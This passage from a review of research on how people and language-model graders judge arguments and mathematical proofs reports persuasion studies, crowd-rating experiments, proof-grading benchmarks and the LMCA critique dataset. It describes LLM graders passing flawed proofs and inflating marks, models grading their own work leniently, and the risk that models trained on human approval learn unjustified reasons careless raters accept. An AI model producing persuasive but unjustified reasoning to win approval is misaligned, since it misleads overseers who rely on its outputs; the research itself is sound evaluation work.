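| Wrong, social questions | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Right, general questions | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Wrong, general questions | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

The most reliable comparison is between the "For" and "Against" columns, because it doesn't depend on the earlier study. Switching between an argument for an answer and one against it moved the mean rating of wrong answers by 0.96 on the social questions and 0.90 on the general ones. It moved the mean rating of right answers by 1.12 and 0.63. On the social questions, an argument against the right answer brought that answer's mean rating below "plausible". Argument length had almost no relation to how far ratings moved, so it does not explain the effect.

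On average, people rated right answers above wrong ones in every condition, but by less when every answer came with an argument in its favour than when none did. The gap in average ratings shrank from 1.77 on the social questions and 1.94 on the general ones to about 1.0 on both.

Showing both arguments together only partly solved the problem. Ratings for wrong answers ended up close to where they had started, but ratings for right answers stayed 0.75 and 0.65 below their original levels. This makes sense if people treat a weak objection and a sound argument as roughly equal, because the two then pull the rating towards the middle. It could also mean the raters were more cautious than those in the earlier study.

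The 17 language models, which gave 13,600 ratings of the same material, were easier to sway. Changing the direction of the argument moved their mean ratings by 1.3 to 2.0 points, depending on the questions, the answer and the group of models. When shown both arguments, they rated right answers lower and wrong answers higher. Ratings from OpenAI's models moved the most, and Palta and colleagues suspect this is because an OpenAI model wrote the arguments. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. The human results will not become dated in the same way, though newer models may well write more persuasive arguments than GPT-4o did.

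### When an explanation sounds plausible but changes nothing

People can also find an explanation plausible without acting on it. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last in the contest. They then showed everyone predictions from a supposed AI, which they had set to be right half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations by ChatGPT, which had been told that a randomly chosen line of the lyrics had influenced the prediction most. The explanations were therefore unfaithful, and they were also poor justifications, since a random line of lyrics is weak evidence of how a song placed.

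The explanations did not make people more likely to follow the predictions. When a prediction contradicted their own guess, people switched about 8% of the time, with or without explanations. Ten people without explanations and seven with them switched at least once. With so few switches, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People may also be reluctant to give up a guess they have already committed to.

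People's written comments afterwards were more favourable. Most of the 23 who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things the AI was not supposed to know, such as how the singer delivered the song. The group with explanations also reported slightly more trust in the AI, though only 31 people across both groups answered those questions. The photocopier experiment raised the possibility that people act on reasons they don't find good, whereas these people called explanations plausible but did not act on them. Finding out how people judge reasons therefore requires asking about the reasons directly, and even then "plausible" may be a weak endorsement.

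### What crowd workers' preferences measure

Developers often ask crowd workers which of two texts is better, and model-written rationales have done well in these comparisons for years. *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared rationales from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, with ones crowd workers wrote for the same 250 commonsense questions. Three workers judged each pair, and they preferred the model's rationale 67.2% of the time. They thought the model's rationales gave more new information, justified the answer more fully and did more to rule out the other options, but they also found them more repetitive.

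This doesn't show that the workers rewarded unjustified reasons. The model's rationales may well have been better. Every answer in the comparison was correct, and workers were told to treat it as correct even if they disagreed, so the comparison can't show whether they would also prefer a fluent rationale for a wrong answer. The workers also agreed with one another only a little more than they would have by chance, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

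It is also unclear how high a standard the human-written rationales set. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) took explanations from the same crowd-written collection and judged only whether each one gave a valid line of reasoning for the answer. Three members of the team rated each explanation, and on average they found only 49% valid. A model could therefore beat these explanations in a head-to-head comparison and still give many bad reasons.

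In a separate exercise, Mishra and colleagues had crowd workers rate the model's rationales one at a time. Overall acceptability averaged 5.83 out of 7 on the commonsense questions and 5.89 on elementary science questions. The workers' overall ratings correlated with their ratings for sufficiency, at 0.76 and 0.80. These correlations may reflect a generally good impression rather than a reward for justification, because the same person gave both ratings, and someone who likes a text may score it highly on everything. On the science questions, overall ratings also had a correlation of 0.62 with ratings for grammar, which has nothing to do with whether a reason is sufficient. Telling the two explanations apart would require a separate expert judgement of sufficiency.

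Mishra and colleagues also ran a small study in which some of the model's answers were wrong. The 22 participants, all from an industrial research lab, answered 15 questions themselves. After each one, they saw the model's answer with a rationale. The model was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 66% of the time for the others. Those who saw the less accurate model had a worse impression of its rationales, even when they agreed with its answer.

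It is reasonable to trust a source less after it makes mistakes, and these participants could recognise the mistakes because the questions were about common knowledge and simple science. But a rationale that justifies its answer deserves the same score whatever else the model got wrong, so raters should not know which model wrote which text.

Kunz and colleagues tested whether the explanations that people rate highly are also the most useful. They trained two versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One learned only to write explanations, while the other also learned to choose answers. On the commonsense questions, raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the explanations from the first version and 10.7% of those from the second. A separate program then used the explanations to pick answers, and it was right 46.0% of the time with the better-rated explanations and 46.8% with the others.

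These models are now of historical interest, and the result doesn't mean that the raters were wrong. A false explanation can help a program reach the right answer if it happens to contain words that point to it, but this doesn't make the explanation a justification. Developers therefore need separate tests for usefulness and justification. They can't treat high human ratings as proof that explanations will help another system, or treat such help as proof that the reasons are good.

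### Whether a stated reason is evidence in itself

Giving credit to a reason without checking it can be defended. Brem and Rips suggest that relying on explanations may be a valuable rule of thumb for people who lack knowledge of a subject. One argument for this is that people often find it easier to give a reason for something true than for something false, and someone who is only guessing may admit it or say nothing. If so, a claim is somewhat more likely to be true when the speaker offers a reason for it, even before anyone examines the reason.

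A made-up example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose half of the claims that people make are true, and that they give a reason for 80% of their true claims but only 40% of their false ones. The probability that a claim is true, given that it comes with a reason, is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67.

If people give reasons twice as often for true claims as for false ones, a listener who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true should raise that to 67% after hearing a reason, without checking anything. The size of the increase depends entirely on that ratio.

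A language model that always supplies a reason removes that difference. If it gives a reason for 100% of true claims and 100% of false ones, the probability stays at 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Palta and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for and against every answer, so the existence of an argument carried no information about which answers were right, but people's ratings still changed.

The content of a reason can still be informative, but only to a reader who checks it. Suppose half of the model's claims are true and it gives a reason for each one. A reader finds a fault in 60% of the reasons for false claims and wrongly objects to 10% of those for true ones. A claim whose reason passes the check then has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%, chance of being true. A reader who accepts every reason that sounds good would learn nothing if the model can make its reasons for true and false claims sound equally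 good.

Raters who are used to human conversation may understandably treat a stated reason as evidence that an answer is right if they don't know that a model wrote every argument because it was told to. Telling raters how the arguments were produced might help. A developer could also let the model decline to give a reason when it has none. A stated reason would then be evidence again, provided that the model declined more often when its answer was wrong.

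Even where the defence works, it justifies believing the conclusion, not giving the reason a high score. All the rationales for "91 is not prime" had the same true conclusion. A rater who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 needs no more evidence for that conclusion, but still has to decide whether "91 is divisible by 3" is a good reason. A rater who gives that rationale a high score because its author probably had a better reason in mind is rating the author instead of the text.

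### What expertise, time and incentives change

Expertise helps people judge arguments carefully, but doesn't guarantee it. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which scientists and students were told to judge arguments by their internal consistency and by whether they contained fallacies, such as circular reasoning. The students relied on their intuition or prior opinions instead about 43% of the time, and the scientists about 27% of the time.

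A rater needs knowledge of the subject as well as skill in argument. Without subject knowledge, it is hard to spot a false premise or think of another explanation. But someone can know the subject well and still miss a fault in the structure of an argument. Take the claim that if the square of a whole number n is even, then n is even. Here is a proposed proof:

1. Let n be even, so that n = 2k for some whole number k.
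2. Then n² = 4k².
3. This is even, which completes the proof.

A reader who checks the calculation one line at a time will find no mistake, because each line is correct. But the proof starts by assuming that the number is even, which is what it was supposed to show. It establishes that even numbers have even squares, which is the converse of the claim that a number with an even square is even. A valid proof could start with an odd number, 2k + 1, and show that its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is also odd, so a number with an even square can't be odd. The fault may be easier to miss because both the claim and its converse are true and well known. Raters should write down what a proof has to show before they check its steps.

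More time gives raters the chance to do this. Cooper and colleagues' main rater improved her ratings by rechecking them, which suggests that some of her first errors came from haste rather than a lack of expertise. But time alone won't help someone who can't think of an alternative explanation, and philosophers with plenty of time still disagree about some counterexamples.

A flat fee per item discourages careful rating, because someone who spends one minute on a critique that needs ten earns ten times as much per hour. Hourly pay, which Palta and colleagues used, removes the reward for rushing but does not reward care. None of these studies compared different ways of paying raters, so the evidence that higher stakes lead to closer attention is indirect and comes mainly from the requests for large favours at the photocopier, where the samples were small.

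One way to reward care directly is to mix in rationales that experts have already labelled and pay raters a bonus for judging them correctly. These should include equal numbers of justified and unjustified rationales, all with correct conclusions, so that raters can't earn the bonus by rejecting everything or checking only the answer. Raters also shouldn't be able to recognise the labelled rationales, or they may save their effort for those. This matters most when developers train models on human approval, because a model can learn to give the unjustified reasons that careless raters accept.

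## How language-model graders score mathematical proofs

Mathematical proofs are the clearest test of whether a grader can tell a justified rationale from one that only looks justified. Every step must follow from earlier ones, so an expert who rejects a proof can identify the step that fails, and a second expert can check the objection. Many problems also state the claim to prove. All attempts at such a problem share one true conclusion, as matched versions do, so a grader can't score them by checking the answer.

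Experts largely agree on whether a proof is correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges label 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, or had come close to qualifying. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, not because the judges had different ideas of what a proof needs.

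However, only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a correct proof either. On contest problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% when the judges also required a correct proof, and o3's fell by almost 30%.

### Seven graders and 1,360 university proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, compared LLM graders with experts on 272 problems from ten fields of university mathematics. Five models attempted every problem, which makes 1,360 attempts. The 48 experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent more than 1,000 hours on the grading. Two of them read each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. That comes to at least 22 minutes per reading. They used six scores:

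| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a fact left unexplained |
| 0.75 | One small error that does not spread |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or a medium-sized one that affects later steps |
| 0.25 | A large early error, or small ones throughout |
| 0 | No proof, a proof of something else, or one that relies on made-up facts |

A proof passes if it scores 0.9 or more. Experts gave full credit to any complete proof, even if its approach differed from the reference solution's. Seven LLM graders then scored the same proofs on the same scale, using a rubric for each problem.

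The experts' mean score was 0.795. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.901, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.878, Gemini 3.0 Pro 0.855 and GPT-5.2 Pro 0.830, so these four graders inflated scores by 0.035 to 0.106 on average. Inflation was much higher in some fields, peaking at 0.36 for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen, both in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging things. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.20 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.18 in their worst fields. Gonzalez and colleagues report these four peaks in their abstract, where a reader could easily mistake them for overall averages.

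A grader can inflate the score only of a weak proof, so some of the difference between fields comes from how many of the proofs were weak. In differential equations, the experts passed every proof by Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even a grader that passed everything would have made no false passes on them. In combinatorics, the experts passed only 27.3% of Sonnet's proofs and 9.1% of those by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Such a grader would therefore seem far worse at combinatorics than at differential equations.

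Overall pass rates have a similar problem because they don't show how a grader treats the proofs that experts failed, which matters most. The experts passed 67.7% of all proofs and Llama passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts failed. The table converts the published rates into numbers per 1,000 proofs.

| Grader | Good proofs passed (of 677) | Bad proofs passed (of 323) | Total passed |
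|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 660 | 242 | 902 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 618 | 123 | 741 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 594 | 128 | 722 |

DeepSeek-V3's total comes closest to the experts' 677, but only because the 128 bad proofs it passed were partly offset by the 83 good ones it failed. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores followed the experts' most closely overall, with a correlation of 0.69, but it still passed 38% of the proofs the experts failed.

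Some of these false passes are minor. If the experts gave a proof 0.75 for one contained error and a grader gave it 0.9, the scores were only one step apart, but this counts the same as passing a proof whose whole argument fails. When the team asked only for pass or fail, the lenient graders still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected, so the position of the pass mark doesn't fully explain the false passes.

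Some graders were too strict in some fields. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 below the experts on average, and DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 below. In algorithms, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored slightly below the experts, by 0.07 and 0.05. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that these graders give lower scores to proofs that leave routine steps implicit, while experts accept such omissions.

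One of the false passes involves a missing assumption that is easy to check by hand. A plane graph is a set of points with lines between them that don't cross. Its dual has one new point in each region of the plane and one new line across each old line. The regions of the dual match the original points one to one only if the original graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any point to any other. For example, if a graph is two points with no line between them, the plane around them is a single region, so the dual is a single point with one region around it, which can't match both original points.

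The expert gave 0.5 to proofs that left out this assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9 and called the construction "mathematically sound". That proof is fluent and would work for connected graphs, the kind most readers would picture.

Graders also gave credit where there was no proof. When a solver timed out, its output was a restatement of the problem followed by an error message. The experts gave these outputs 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5. In one case, it wrote that the credit was "only for including the correct problem context and formatting". It wrote this after giving the score, so it may not be the actual reason for the score.

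Another of the team's examples is less convincing. The problem asked for a function that belongs to the function space with exponent p but to no space in the same family with a different exponent. The solver's function failed for every exponent below p. GPT-5.2 Pro found this error and gave the proof 0.5 for establishing part of what the problem asked. Gonzalez and colleagues call that highly lenient, but the score seems defensible under their own scale because the proof established half of the result.

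### Credit for incomplete contest proofs

Contest proofs get marks from 0 to 7, and most of the marks in between are for partial progress. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro can give such marks in a single pass. The model read a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then checked the proof step by step for errors and gave a mark. One set of proofs was Gemini's own solutions to 90 problems from IMO shortlists. The other was model-written solutions to the 2025 IMO and its American counterpart, the USAMO, taken from MathArena, a website that publishes human marks for such solutions.

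On both sets, Gemini gave too many points to proofs that deserved 0 to 4, and was much more accurate on those that deserved 5 or more. Mahdavi and colleagues describe an optimistic bias and a tendency to give credit for incomplete outlines. An outline may list the right steps in the right order without carrying out the hard one, so its statements can all be true and relevant but not sufficient to prove the result.

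Gemini's errors were large. On the MathArena proofs, its marks were off by 2.32 points on average, compared with about 1.87 if every proof had been given the average mark. Gemini came within one point of the human mark 32% of the time, whereas always giving the most common mark would have done so 56% of the time. On the shortlist problems, its average error was 1.76 points, slightly worse than the 1.68 for a constant mark, but it came within one point half the time, compared with 31% for the most common mark.

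Gemini's marks still correlated with human marks, at 0.67 on MathArena and 0.60 on the shortlist problems. They separated better proofs from worse ones to some extent, but anyone who used them without adjustment would have credited the solvers with a lot of progress they hadn't made.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found the same bias in six graders. Their experts marked 435 proofs of 145 contest problems, written by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When the graders had neither a reference solution nor a rubric, all six gave marks that were too high on average:

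| Grader | Score inflation, in points out of 7 |
|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 |

The weakest graders can be nearly useless on bad proofs. Ma and colleagues also collected proofs by two small models, about 70% of which deserved no marks. GPT-4o's marks for these proofs were off by 3.9 points on average.

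### Three kinds of undeserved credit

ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues built, gives o3 a reference solution and a rubric for the problem, runs it five times and takes the median mark. To see where it still goes wrong, the team read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' mark by two points or more. They found three patterns in the marks that were too high, and they illustrate each with a problem from the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad.

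Some proofs got credit for looking complete even though their central claims were false. They had the sections, lemmas and final condition that the rubric led the grader to expect. In one, o3 did several correct calculations but then rewrote a key condition incorrectly, which made a range of number pairs seem to satisfy it when they don't.

In other cases, ProofGrader scored a fatal gap as an omission. DeepSeek-R1 based an entire argument on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. The expression is negative for some values, so the argument fails. ProofGrader tends to give partial credit for such a claim, as if it only lacked a justification, even though a false claim can't be justified.

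The third pattern is giving credit for an impressive method without checking whether it applies. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an elaborate argument that assigned heights to the parts of a diagram, but it never checked that the paths don't cross or that the resulting order is consistent, and the proof depends on both. ProofGrader still rewarded the argument's overall structure and technical vocabulary.

A problem from the 2022 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, shows how much can depend on one such condition. Let p be a number from 0 to 1/2, and let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent random numbers that each equal 1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise. We multiply each by a whole number and add the results. The task is to find every p for which 0 is at least as likely as any other total, whatever multipliers we choose. The answer is every p from 0 to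 1/4.

o3 wrote a proof that relied on a property called log-concavity. A list of probabilities is log-concave if the square of each one is at least the product of its two neighbours and no zeros lie between positive entries. An argument from this property typically has three steps:

1. Each term in the sum has log-concave probabilities.
2. Adding independent terms preserves log-concavity.
3. A symmetric log-concave list is highest in the middle, so 0 is the most likely total.

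Steps 2 and 3 are standard facts. Step 1 is true when the multiplier is 1 and p is at most 1/3. With p = 0.3, for example, the probabilities of −1, 0 and 1 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and 0.4² = 0.16 is more than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. But with a multiplier of 2, the possible values are −2, 0 and 2, so the probability of 1 is zero. Its square is less than the product of its neighbours' probabilities, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Larger multipliers also leave zeros between the possible values, so step 1 is false for any multiplier above 1.

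This might still look like a detail that a few extra lines could fix. To see that it isn't, take the total X₁ + 2X₂ with p = 0.3:

- The total is 0 only if both numbers are 0, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- The total is 1 if X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, or if X₁ = −1 and X₂ = 1, which has probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.21.

So 1 is more likely than 0. If step 1 held for all multipliers, the argument would also work for p = 0.3 and prove something false. Multipliers larger than 1 are the hard part of the problem and need a different idea.

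Without a reference solution or rubric, o3 gave this proof 7 out of 7 and labelled it "essentially correct". With both, it detected that log-concavity fails and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs whose scores differed most between these two set-ups, all by at least four points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental error.

### Where graders come close to experts

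ProofGrader marks proofs too high about as often as too low. Its mark was more than one point too high on 10.8% of the proofs and more than one point too low on 12.2%, and its average inflation was almost exactly zero. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 abandoned a bad first attempt and then wrote a valid proof, but ProofGrader marked it down heavily for the discarded attempt. ProofGrader also deducted marks twice for the same flaw, and in one geometry proof by o3 it treated a whole chain of steps as unproven because of a mislabelled point.

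Only proofs that deserve 5 or less can get two marks too many, and they make up more than 70% of the set, so ProofGrader over-marked at most about 15% of them by that much. This rules out the possibility that nearly every weak proof got extra marks, which would be a problem even if the grader's errors were balanced overall.

When two human experts marked the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader was within one point of the final mark 77.7% of the time. This comparison may make ProofGrader look slightly better than it is, because it used the same rubrics as the experts, who could also consult an AI-written assessment while they marked.

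Dekoninck and colleagues asked graders a simpler question, whether a proof is correct. On 292 proofs, GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the human judges 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it took a majority vote over five runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them 85.4% of the time in a single run, o3 83.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 70.6% and GPT-4.1 61.4%. Since 64% of the proofs were incorrect, a grader that rejected every proof would have scored higher than GPT-4.1.

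GPT-5's result is close to the 90.4% agreement between two human judges, and Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that it judges proofs as well as people do. The human figure measures agreement, not accuracy. If two judges make mistakes independently and agree 90.4% of the time, each is wrong about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 would be wrong about 6% of the time, so the conclusion roughly holds. But the mistakes may not be independent. If subtle errors in a proof tend to fool everyone who reads it, both people and GPT-5 are less accurate than these estimates suggest.

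These figures also imply that GPT-5 passed at most about 17% of the 187 incorrect proofs, because it disagreed with the human verdict on only about 31 proofs in total. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, passed 38% of the failing proofs in QEDBench.

Models grade their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.4% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 81% to 92% of those by three other models, and o3 and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many, even with a reference solution and rubric, while its marks for o3's proofs were about right on average. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism between models of the same family after accounting for proof quality. Using a different model as the grader is still safer.

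In the most recent check, from October 2026, Hasan, Jain and Samin (*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempt 57 olympiad problems. Thirty-five came from 2026 contests and 22 from the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, an earlier collection of proof problems. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, with 7 for a complete proof, 6 or 5 for a proof with one or two minor defects, and 0 for anything else. A panel of IMO medalists then checked 50 of the proofs and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 48 about whether the model had solved the problem.

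That is 96% agreement, with a 95% interval from about 87% to 99%. The number of false passes consistent with that figure depends on how many of the proofs were bad. If 25 of the 50 had been bad and the grader had rejected every one, its true false-pass rate could still be as high as 11%, because a grader with that rate would reject all 25 bad proofs about one time in twenty.

### Why the results differ

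Graders get good results on tasks that don't require fine judgements about partly correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol could give a proof only a score of 0 or a score of at least 5, and Dekoninck and colleagues asked only for a verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues note that their own grader would have done well if they had asked only whether each proof was correct. Results also depend on where the pass mark is set. Hasan and colleagues pass a proof with two minor defects, whereas QEDBench fails a proof for a single small error. Many of the failing proofs in QEDBench are therefore nearly right, and those are the hardest to classify.

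The studies also use different mathematics. QEDBench uses university material, while most of the other problems come from contests for school students. Hasan and colleagues left out geometry because models turn it into algebra that is too long for people to check in practice. ProofGrader failed most often on algebra and geometry, which each accounted for about a quarter of its failures. A result like 48 out of 50 may therefore not carry over to geometry or to university courses. Some graders also had reference solutions or detailed rubrics, which helped considerably in the study by Ma and colleagues.

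Finally, the graders differ in age, and developers have since replaced all seven used in QEDBench, along with o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the 2025 studies. Three of QEDBench's four highest inflation figures come from Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 Max and DeepSeek-V3, which were already dated when the study appeared. Newer graders can do much better on the same proofs, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.1.

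But the models that write the proofs are improving too, which makes grading harder. ProofGrader's average error was 0.93 points on proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.43 on the two small models' proofs, most of which were plainly wrong. Anyone relying on a grader should therefore retest it whenever a stronger model starts writing the proofs.

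## How language-model graders score arguments that have no answer key

Experts can usually settle a dispute about a proof by checking the disputed step, but disputes in philosophy, ethics, strategy and law are often harder. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody can realistically verify an answer, there is no widely accepted method for resolving it, and people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is one example. On such questions, the only standard for a grader is what experts think of the argument.

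Without an answer key, it is harder to establish that a grader has made a mistake. When a grader and an expert disagree about a proof, one of them has usually missed something, but when the disagreement is about a moral argument, they may be applying different standards for how much the argument needs to show. A test of the grader therefore has to measure how well experts agree with one another as well as how well the grader agrees with them.

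### The LMCA dataset

The is/ought example comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), Cooper and colleagues' dataset of positions and critiques. The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, philosophy coursework and other sources, and cover topics including ethics, decision theory, politics and risks from AI. The first version, from September 2025, had 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by language models. Raters scored the critiques on these seven scales, each from 0 to 1.

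| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
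| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Separate scales let a rater record that a critique is true but irrelevant, by giving it 1 for correctness and 0 overall. The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a position gives Z a 75% chance because X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either would be enough for Z. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3, since refuting X would lower the chance of Z from 75% to 50%. If it half refutes X, the product is about 1/6. Raters then adjust the overall score for insight, clarity and errors.

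Raters can agree on the product of centrality and strength while scoring each differently. In one example, the position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because voters can be honest without thinking about strategy. The critique is that someone who likes two candidates almost equally and hates a third still has to decide strategically whether to approve both. One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Both products are about 0.33, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters on the product rather than on each scale separately.

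Under the rubric, a critique that merely expresses disagreement should get a low score, and one that says only that the position fails to justify its claims should generally get zero for strength. The rubric also gives no credit for appealing to what most philosophers think, or for making a point that anyone who holds the position must already have considered, such as simply that a policy could have downsides.

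Raters can find it hard to tell what a position has already taken into account. One position proposes that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live, and that planners should not override this right for the sake of equality. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about whether someone who proposes forced relocation has already accepted overriding that right, and discussion did not resolve the disagreement.

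Raters also have to decide how much background knowledge to assume. In one ethical example, the position is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique is that the choice makes no one worse off, because the child would not otherwise have existed. This relies on person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone. Many people find such views compelling at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to them. The raters tried to balance the critique's initial appeal against its strength in light of those objections, and sometimes disagreed about the right balance. Anyone who writes instructions for a grader can avoid part of this problem by specifying which objections it should treat as known.

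Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five others rated smaller shares, so LMCA largely reflects one researcher's judgement. When two raters' scores were far apart, they discussed the item, and either could add a revised rating if the other pointed out something they had missed. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the best LLM graders. This catches mistakes, but it may make the graders look slightly better than they are, because her mistakes are less likely to be caught when the models made them too.

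Experts still agreed with one another more closely than with GPT-5, the best model of the time. Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of the same critiques, and his ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a weighted average of errors across the scales. GPT-5's ratings of those critiques differed from hers by 0.208. Two other raters differed from her by 0.151 and 0.159.

### How well models rank critiques

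Cooper and colleagues compare graders mainly by weighted pairwise ranking error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the error is the gap between the expert's two ratings if the grader reverses the expert's order, half that gap if the grader scores the two equally, and zero if the grader matches the expert's order. Averaging these errors over each position's pairs, and then over all positions, gives the grader's score, where lower is better.

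Here is an invented example with three critiques of one position.

| Critique | Expert | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The grader reverses A and B, which adds 0.50. It ties A and C, which adds half of 0.80, or 0.40. It gets B and C right. The error is

(0.50 + 0.40 + 0) / 3 = 0.30.

This grader does slightly worse than random guessing. Guessing would reverse each pair half the time, so its expected error is half the average gap, or (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.30) / 6 = 0.27.

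The measure doesn't account for how high the scores are. A grader that gave A, B and C scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 would have an error of zero, even though it gave C 0.75 more than the expert did. A grader can therefore have a low ranking error and still give arguments much more credit than they deserve.

In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested models on 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. The error was 0.115 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random guessing. Since the expected error from guessing is half the average gap between paired critiques, the average gap in this set was about 0.35. GPT-5's error was 23% of that gap, compared with 50% for guessing.

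Extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train it mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. But the basic prompt already told every model to think step by step, so the result shows only that extra thinking added little. In a later, small comparison, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that Claude Opus 4.8's error rose from 0.050 to 0.065 when it had to rate arguments without writing out any reasoning. For Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model, the error rose from 0.100 to 0.108.

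The dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now lists LMCA results on a different scale, where higher is better. The score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even a model that judged the critiques as well as possible would score only about 85.

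LMCA also makes up 60% of a broader index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe. The other two parts, worth 20% each, measure whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent and how well it answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, give or take 2.1, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Since it can't have scored more than 100 on either of the other parts, its LMCA score must have been at least about

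(73.6 − 20 − 20) / 0.6 = 56.

No model was close to 85 on LMCA at that date. Scores on the index had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027.

Neither the ranking error nor a correlation can show whether scores are too high overall. A tester has to look at the scores themselves to find out how much credit weak arguments receive.

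### High scores for worthless critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports such scores for Qwen 3.6-27B before any training on expert ratings. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or below.

| Who wrote the critique | Number | Mean score from Qwen | Share scored 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% |

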